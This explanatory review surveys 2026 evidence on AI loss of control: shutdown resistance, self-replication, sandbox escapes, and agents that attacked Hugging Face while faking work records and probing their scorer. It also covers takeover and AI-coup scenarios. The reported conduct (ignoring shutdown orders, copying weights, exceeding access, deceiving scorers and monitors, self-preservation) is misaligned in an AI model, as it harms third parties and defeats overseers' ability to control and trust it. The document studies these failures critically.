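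The agents failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests based on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent of those based on another, and 1.4 per cent of those based on real developers' sessions. The small open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7 per cent of tests based on the second set, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any setting.

In a smaller experiment without signatures, Fable 5's rate on the second set rose from zero to 23 per cent and Qwen's to 47.5 per cent. Some of this was sensible caution. When the experimenters hid a false shutdown order in a file, Fable 5 obeyed it in one case out of 32, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been much readier to obey genuine orders, obeyed it in 26. If a model readily obeys shutdown orders but can't check who is giving them, a stranger can easily stop it too.

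Uncertainty about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly exhausted, it took this as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most failures on the standard tasks, the agent just kept working without issuing a refusal, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

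These rates are far below Palisade's original ones, but the two experiments measured different things. Palisade's models could interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues blocked the agents' commands and recorded only how the agents responded to an order that had already arrived. The researchers point out that an agent would have scored perfectly if it had talked its operator out of giving the order.

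Other experiments have looked for resistance that no assigned task explains. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI model against their users' wishes. Every model tested did so at least sometimes, and also protected itself. The models introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be better behaved than they were, and copied model weights out of the place where they belonged. Nobody had told them to protect another model, so these results are harder to attribute to conflicting instructions. However, finding that every model did something at least once is weaker evidence than finding that they did it often, and a scenario about a threatened AI may prompt a model to act out a familiar story.

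### Can models copy themselves?

Autonomous replication matters because switching off a developer's servers would not stop a model that could run copies of itself on other people's computers. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results.

The study in favour was *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves to another device, without saying how, and gave each ten attempts. They counted an attempt as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered messages. Eleven systems succeeded. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

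Black and colleagues tested models on RepliBench, a set of tasks from AISI that covers the separate skills a model would need to spread, such as obtaining computing power. They concluded that the models of early 2025 still fell short of being able to do this.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues tested whether a system could set up a working copy of itself on a machine it was allowed to reach. They used mostly open models, whose files were available to copy, because a copy of an agent that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI turns them off. RepliBench covers more of what a model would need to keep running on its own, including paying for or otherwise obtaining a machine. A system can be good at copying itself to an available machine but hopeless at obtaining one. Neither study followed a system that kept copying itself for long against realistic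 efforts to stop it.

Models have improved since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, although AISI stresses that it saw the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments. In *SOCK* (2025), another set of replication tests, eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task.

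A harder test required an agent to gain access to another machine and get a working copy of a model running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports success rates of 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 14 per cent for Opus 4.5, zero for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate was 33 per cent when refused attempts were excluded, so refusals accounted for more of its unsuccessful attempts than lack of skill did. The makers of these commercial models keep the weights on their own servers, so the agents presumably copied some other model.

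The figures for Opus 4.5 show why tests of separate skills can give a very different impression from a test of the whole job. It gained access to the other machine in 37 of 43 attempts, obtained the model's files in 32 of those, started the copy in 26 and got an answer from it in six. Multiplying the success rates of the four stages gives

0.86 × 0.86 × 0.81 × 0.23 ≈ 0.14

The first three of the four rates look alarmingly high, but the low rate at the last stage keeps the overall rate down. The overall rate could therefore rise very quickly with improvement at that stage. If Opus 4.5 had done as well at the last stage as at the one before it, its overall rate would have been nearly 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 succeeded at the last stage all 12 times it got that far.

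All these tests measure what a model can do when told to. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on another task learned that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. They had designed the situation to see whether this could happen, so the cases are poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

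### From separate skills to a whole failure

Uuk and colleagues complain that researchers usually test these properties one at a time, when a real loss of control would need several together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine them. They gave 13 models 29 tests and condensed the results into three scores, for harmful motives (*M*), the capability to act on them (*C*) and success in evading monitors (*E*). The overall risk score is

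risk = *M* × *C* × *E*

Because the three scores are multiplied, a model with a low score on any one of them gets a low total, however capable it is. Huang and colleagues then tested the models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved something harmful and an older model, GPT-4.1, missed it when reviewing the record afterwards. The correlation between a model's risk score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it was better at evading the monitor.

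This is useful evidence that short tests can identify the models that will do worst in longer simulations. The result is unsurprising, though, because Huang and colleagues built each simulated case from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion on the same list that they had tested. The correlation for individual scenarios was only 0.57, and the behaviour that the score predicts is still simulated.

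### When the failure rate drops

The newest figures on models leaving a sandbox look encouraging. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

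Such a fall could mean that the newer models respect boundaries better, or that they more often realise that somebody is testing them. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, crosses the boundary at a rate *a* when it suspects one, and at a rate *b* when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

A hypothetical model might always behave well when it suspects a test (*a* = 0) and otherwise misbehave as often as Mythos 5 did in these tests (*b* = 39 per cent). If it suspected a test 92 per cent of the time, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 3.1 per cent. That share is plausible for Mythos 5.2, which considered the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of runs in AISI's alignment evaluation.

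The comparison with Opus 5.5 counts against this explanation. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, so if suspicion caused the low rate, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. It did almost equally well. This isn't conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic says the suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

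Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. Mythos 5 had attacked real targets partly because it took them for part of a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers put 12 models in a fictional AI company where the agent objected to an experiment that its managers had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Gemini also said it might be in a test more often than any other model did. It interfered secretly in seven of the 12 runs where it said this and four of the eight where it didn't. With so few runs, this difference is almost no evidence that suspicion affected its behaviour.

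The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is good evidence that behaviour in this kind of test can vary greatly within one family of models, but it doesn't give the rate for real work. More realistic tests would give a closer estimate, and the recorded sessions that Biyani and colleagues used are a promising source of them. They asked two other AI models to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The standard programming tasks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98, while the recorded sessions averaged 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. These scores don't show whether the agent under test would find the sessions equally realistic.

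### The chimpanzee problem

Some scientists doubt the usual interpretation of such experiments, even when the model has not detected that it is being tested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Several teams reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into something like sentences. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of the signing was a response to the teachers' prompts. As Uuk and colleagues summarise the warning for AI, researchers may credit models with human-like strategy when they lack both a good theory and rigorous controls.

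The criticism fits some of the evidence well. Most experiments on strategic deception strongly guided the model towards deceiving somebody, and in one famous study the deception became much rarer when the researchers left out explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that plot to survive, so a model given the opening of such a story may continue it. DeepMind's work on the maths quiz added the kind of control that was missing. It varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and the model's apparent will to live then looked much more like confusion over instructions.

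One reply is that the comparison matters less for safety than for psychology. A chimpanzee that only imitates its teachers doesn't have language, but an agent that disables its shutdown because it misread a puzzle has still disabled it. This seems right about the harm in a single case, but what to expect in the next one depends on why the agent did it. A model that is acting out a story should stop when the story changes, while a model with a lasting aim should look for another way to achieve it.

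Another reply is that striking cases are useful because developers need a concrete example of a failure before they can measure it and guard against it. Lynch and colleagues say they searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models. They add that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models. A model's low failure rate may mean only that the researchers hadn't found the version of the scenario in which it would fail.

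## What happened when AI systems left their test environments in 2026?

In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, examined whether the agents already working inside AI companies could set up a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents that operates on its own when no person knows about it or has approved it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

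METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, sorts the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that looked hard for it could probably have removed it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

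METR disclosed limits on its independence. The companies could not veto the report, as some could with earlier evaluations, but any of them could have dropped out silently, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It depends on good relations with these companies, and it admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader said that METR needs the companies more than they need METR. This kind of pressure favours reassuring findings, so it gives little reason to doubt that agents could start a rogue deployment, but more reason to doubt that the deployment would be easy to remove.

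### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for a total of six days. They give their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

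OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, some for days. Roughly 1,200 found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form.

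The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree, assigning one another jobs, setting up mailboxes and agreeing rules about who could change shared files. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the organisation was rather shaky. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

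According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used other people's accounts on several outside services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Booth reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

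The attack faded partly by accident. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by then the eleven most important coordinators had all gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not connect its own models with the attack until 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its weights. Four days later, however, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

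### Two months of warnings

The agents had been testing their limits since May. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training can't open the files it needs for a spreadsheet task, and tries to get round its network restrictions |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin to leave notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time a team at OpenAI sees some of the activity |
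| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload an internal service until it fails; OpenAI finds signs of a break-in and replaces the service, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
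| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to discover that the agents were its own |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm two days later was about OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. Agents had by then got deep into those systems, and some of them ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

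OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. An employee told Booth that OpenAI carefully monitors agents on its ordinary internal platform, but that models under test run on a separate system that nobody monitors by default. So the agents went undetected for days without making much effort to hide.

OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they had permission to run, but nobody had permitted what they were doing, which makes the incident a borderline case of a rogue deployment. It also complicates METR's idea of robustness, which is a deployment's ability to survive attempts to remove it. Replacing the service on 6 July wiped out the message board, but agents had built another within about two days. No agent needed to survive the replacement because, by OpenAI's account, training had already reinforced the habit of improvising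 ways to communicate, so new agents had it too. Shutting the model down did end its part in the activity.

### What the agents were trying to do

Each task in the test gave an agent software with a particular flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had broken in. In its first public statement, which later proved incomplete, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions.

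Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For an unsolved task, the chance of coming up there was therefore many times higher than for any of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of the following days trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to fool it. This effort led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer.

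OpenAI wasn't running any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have handed in their flags at the start and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most were interested in both. The main motive seemed to be information about the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Two thirds also showed a more general interest in passwords or shared equipment, as one would expect if access is useful for almost any aim.

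These figures are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check it in detail. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the researchers delegated much of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

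The evidence that the agents knew they were doing wrong is stronger, because many of them wrote it down. One noted that attacking an outside company was beyond its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher asking for access to some data, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that had proposed it obeyed. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

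At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their work to deceive the scorer, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious attempts but can't rule out subtler ones. The agents did not disguise their written reasoning, and they seldom wrote about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were a few harmless-sounding descriptions that they attached to malicious files and code.

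### The other cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. All six came from the misconfigured tests with a real internet connection. Most runs may never have given the model a chance to gain such access, so the rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has one. Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents.

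The three models involved reacted differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Software it released ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, broke into one company's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic took some comfort from the apparent improvement in newer models, but three incidents with different set-ups can't establish a trend. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions, so other incidents have probably gone undetected.

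The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in AISI's testing, Mythos 5 created online profiles and used them to pressure a human software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused. Meta also disclosed an attack by one of its models, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*.

Alibaba's case came earlier in the year and did not involve a hacking test. A research team linked to the Chinese company was training an agent called ROME when it began trying to mine cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn digital money). Nobody had told it to, and it had gone outside its sandbox. Security alarms went off and the agent was stopped, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026). Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*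 stresses that ROME made no conscious decision to go rogue, and explains the mining as a side effect of training by reward. That may well be right, but it is hard to see how the money from mining would have improved the agent's score. Of all the year's cases, this one looks most like an agent collecting resources for general use.

A widely reported escape in April is weaker evidence. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher, but the researchers had instructed it to try to escape. This shows that the model could escape, but not whether it would have tried unprompted.

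### More than half way to takeover?

The investigation left Cotra far more worried. Writing for herself and not for METR, she said that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. In this incident, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted the individual agents, and looked for general ways to defeat the scoring and cover their tracks.

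She argues that another jump that large in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. At the end of August she thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of this within six months, and she regards such a deployment as a possible first step to takeover. She also fears that the next group of agents will hide better, so people may not get such a clear warning again.

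The comparison is convincing as far as scale and cooperation go. The percentage is harder to interpret. It isn't a probability, and nobody has a measure of the distance to takeover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the distance has five parts, and that agents have covered 65 per cent of four of them but only 5 per cent of the fifth, which is deceiving the people in charge. The average is 53 per cent:

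(4 × 65 + 5) / 5 = 53

If takeover requires all five parts, averaging them obscures the most important one. Cotra would presumably answer that the fifth part could change quickly. She grants that the agents were hardly trying to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. They were already falsifying records that people might later read, so she is probably right that they lacked motive more than skill.

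OpenAI's explanation is much less dramatic. In its technical report, it calls the incident "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. When it later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that customers use, the model's tendency to break into other systems during this test fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic likewise calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

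These are good reasons not to expect a customer's chatbot to attack a company soon. Even Lee, who is alarmed by the incidents, agrees that the publicly available models would almost certainly refuse if asked to. However, a hundredfold drop applied to the 700 agents in the attack would still leave seven. Seven agents would probably have achieved far less, but customers run vastly more agents than any single test does.

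The label "outlier" also seems wrong for behaviour that OpenAI's own report traces back over two months. The agent that tried to get round its restrictions on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, not taking a hacking test. OpenAI's review of past training found that cheating, and attempts to exploit equipment that was out of bounds, became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Some of this behaviour had earned reward, so training strengthened it. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. There were also cases at Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Alibaba.

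Nobody knows how many other incidents there have been, because the public record depends largely on what companies choose to reveal. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, because California's and New York's laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

If the trouble was mainly bad tests, it should largely disappear once developers remove impossible tasks, properly isolate the agents and keep the safeguards on. Agents with tasks they can do should have little reason to look for a way out. If Cotra is right about the direction, similar behaviour should keep turning up in ordinary work, agents should increasingly try to hide what they do from people, and when developers close one gap, agents should mostly find another. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem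 is getting harder* (2026) lean towards Cotra's view and say that better security alone won't prevent a repeat.

The evidence so far is mixed. The sharp fall from Mythos 5 to its successor in Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test fits the view that developers can correct the problem, although suspicion of the test may explain some of it. The quick return of the message board after OpenAI erased it supports Cotra's view. So does the spreadsheet agent, at least against the claim that hacking tests are to blame. But impossible tasks played a large part in both May and July, and developers can address those.

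### Freedom or marks?

The evidence strongly suggests that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. They wanted internet access and passwords, but in their written reasoning these were nearly always a means to that score. When Hugging Face locked them out, their reactions didn't look much like those of agents trying to escape. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another considered telling the message board that its password no longer worked.

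In deciding whether to risk their own runs, the agents thought mainly about scores and hardly at all about staying switched on. Some experiments on the scorer were likely to wreck the run of any agent that carried them out, so coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little time left or had already spoiled their chances of passing. One message told an agent to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent with plenty of time left hesitated, concluded that its own prospects were close to nil anyway, and agreed to sacrifice itself. Another withdrew from an experiment because it put the possible benefit below 5 per cent and the risk of failing its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent.

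The pursuit of higher marks doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Agents often shared discoveries that could not improve their own results, and few tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents. The cooperation may therefore have been a learned habit, of the kind Turner describes, that carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

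An agent that is only trying to pass a test is in some ways less frightening than one trying to gain its freedom. It has no use for a stolen password once it has passed, and these agents might have stopped on the first evening if they had been told how simple the scoring was. But the same goal gives an agent a reason to deceive whoever or whatever does the scoring. In July software did the scoring, and the agents mostly ignored people. When an agent's success depends on a person's approval, that person becomes an obstacle to get round, much as the developer did for Mythos 5 in AISI's test.

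## Which outcomes have been proposed, from perfect control to extinction?

People regained control within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, after OpenAI shut down the model behind most of it. Such a failure could end in many other ways, though debates about AI often consider only two, that people keep control of AI or that it kills everyone. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. They fall into five groups.

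| What happens | Tegmark's names |
|---|---|
| People confine a superintelligence and use it | Enslaved god |
| People and superintelligences live side by side | Libertarian utopia |
| A superintelligence rules, guards or restrains people | Benevolent dictator, protector god, gatekeeper, zookeeper |
| People survive and never build one | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion |
| Humanity comes to an end | Conquerors, descendants, self-destruction |

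People control a superintelligence in only one of the twelve futures, and humanity ends in only three. In one of those three, people wipe themselves out before superintelligence exists, for instance in a nuclear war. The other eight include an AI dictator that most people approve of and a surveillance state that bans some kinds of AI research. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is.

### Putting a price on lost control

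In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research proposed a way to compare the bad outcomes. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were specific enough to price. They rate each one on severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm it has begun. They estimate both from economic cost, because worse and longer disasters usually cost more, and convert the cost to a score from 0 to 100:

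score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points to an event's score. An event that scores below 62, equivalent to a cost of about $1.4 billion, is a deviation. This threshold comes from criteria that the US government used to identify disasters of national importance. A coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing is one example of a deviation. The break-in at Hugging Face would presumably be another, judging by the known damage. In a bounded loss of control, the damage is great but people can eventually contain it. A strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible.

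The formula gives these scores for five of the 12 scenarios:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself, robs financial systems and bribes people | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of vital US systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
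| An AI starts a pandemic on the scale of the Black Death | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The cost estimates are very rough. For the security AI, Stix and colleagues worked out what two hurricanes would have cost if they had hit the whole United States as hard as they hit New York, New Jersey and Puerto Rico. The results ranged from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000.

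Some of the results are strange. The email assistant scores higher than the AI that robs financial systems, although the second AI is much further outside human control and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. The $3 billion figure covers only what it steals. A pandemic that kills at least two billion people scores only 4 points less than extinction. Because the scale uses one figure for both severity and persistence, it cannot represent a harm that is minor but permanent.

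Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be the ideal measure. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may help explain why it accounts for four of the 12 scenarios. They leave out good outcomes, as well as the slow loss of human influence, which they exclude because it is too uncertain to price. The three degrees still help separate an expensive mistake from a catastrophe, but they cover only part of the range of outcomes.

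### Control, and who holds it

One proposed outcome is perfect control, in which every AI system always does exactly what its controllers want. This would require training or barriers that work on every system anyone builds, including systems far more capable than people. Much safety research aims for this outcome, and Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario is an extreme version of it. In Conn's summary, the confined machine produces unimaginable technology and wealth, which can do good or harm depending on who controls the machine.

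*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI systems could replace the people whom even a dictator needs: soldiers to use force and officials to run the government. Those people can refuse, and replacing them would remove this check. It would also make a plot easier to keep secret. If a plot needed 1,000 people and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, somebody almost certainly would. If it needed only ten people and many obedient machines, it would stay secret about nine times out of ten.

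Forethought, the research organisation behind the report, thinks the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report describes three things that would make one easier:

- Institutions might replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the person at the top.
- Somebody might build a secret loyalty into a system that other people then trust and use.
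- A few people might have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson discussed three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the state, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. A group might not need a coup. In one ending of *The future of AI*, a set of fictional scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them.

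One remedy is to train AI systems to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegally. But such a system is no longer perfectly obedient, and somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse. To divide that power, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share access to their systems with several other parties and check them for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

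This advice conflicts somewhat with the usual advice for preventing an escape, which is to keep fewer copies in fewer hands because they are easier to guard. However, a reader of the report's summary on LessWrong pointed out that a human coup could also help an AI take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their machines to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to keep the machines in check.

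The argument is strongest if machines can one day do most of the work of an army and a civil service. Until then, plotters would need many people. But a coup that succeeded with such machines could be unusually hard to reverse, because the new rulers would not depend on the population for labour, taxes or soldiers. On Stix and colleagues' scale, such a coup would not count as a loss of control, since the AI would have done what its controllers wanted.

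### Failures that end

A failure can be contained only if somebody notices the trouble, has a way to stop it and accepts the consequences of stopping it. In Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux's scenario about the security AI, people barely contain the failure. The AI treats attempts to shut it down as attacks. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in backups and in the machines' basic software, so recovery is slow and the United States has to ask for foreign aid.

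Containment can mean limiting the harm an AI causes without switching it off. In another ending from the Centre for Future Generations, a company releases a capable model for anyone to download, and a group of researchers gets past its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Hackers use them to attack businesses and local governments, causing billions of dollars of damage. After about a year, better defences reduce the problem to a level society can live with.

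Damage is also a poor guide to how much control people still have. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 that measure control more directly. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. By level 3, it appears repeatedly in real use, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The July break-in is hard to place on this scale because it began in a controlled test but harmed a real company.

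A failure might also end because the AI has no reason to continue. The arguments of Joshua Gans and Peter Salib imply one version, in which an AI declines to build a more powerful successor because the successor might not share its goals. In another, the AI gets control of its own reward signal, sets it to the maximum and loses interest in everything else. This AI would have to be easily satisfied or very short-sighted, because a far-sighted agent would keep gathering resources to protect the signal, as Michael Cohen's argument about the magic box shows.

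Neither version seems a dependable final outcome. An AI that gives itself the maximum score and stops working is a failed product, and its developers would change the training until they had one that kept working. They would be selecting against the trait that made the first one harmless, perhaps without realising it.

In Tegmark's gatekeeper scenario, designers give an AI the goal of preventing anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. People would be free to do almost anything else, but technological progress would stall for ever, and they would have no way to reverse the decision.

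### Sharing the world

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, imagines an AI called Tóngzhì that outgrows its android body, spreads through the material world and leaves people in peace. Bess thinks such an AI might well ignore people, much as people ignore the bacteria in their gut. An AI that ignored people could still harm them, just as people kill gut bacteria by the billion whenever they take antibiotics for something else. It would be safe only if it never needed anything that people depend on, and Bess allows that it might remake the planet in a way that ends biological life.

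*Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, describes a world in which AI systems no longer need people to supply data, hardware or energy, but act like benevolent gods and provide material abundance. This outcome requires the systems to care about people, who would no longer be in charge. The systems might care because their designers managed to make them care, or as a by-product of their human origins.

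Coexistence in Tegmark's libertarian utopia depends on property rights instead of kindness. A simple bargaining model shows what that would take. Suppose an AI could fight people for everything they both want. It would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost it a fraction *c* of what is at stake. The smallest share it would accept in a peaceful deal is then

share = *p* − *c*

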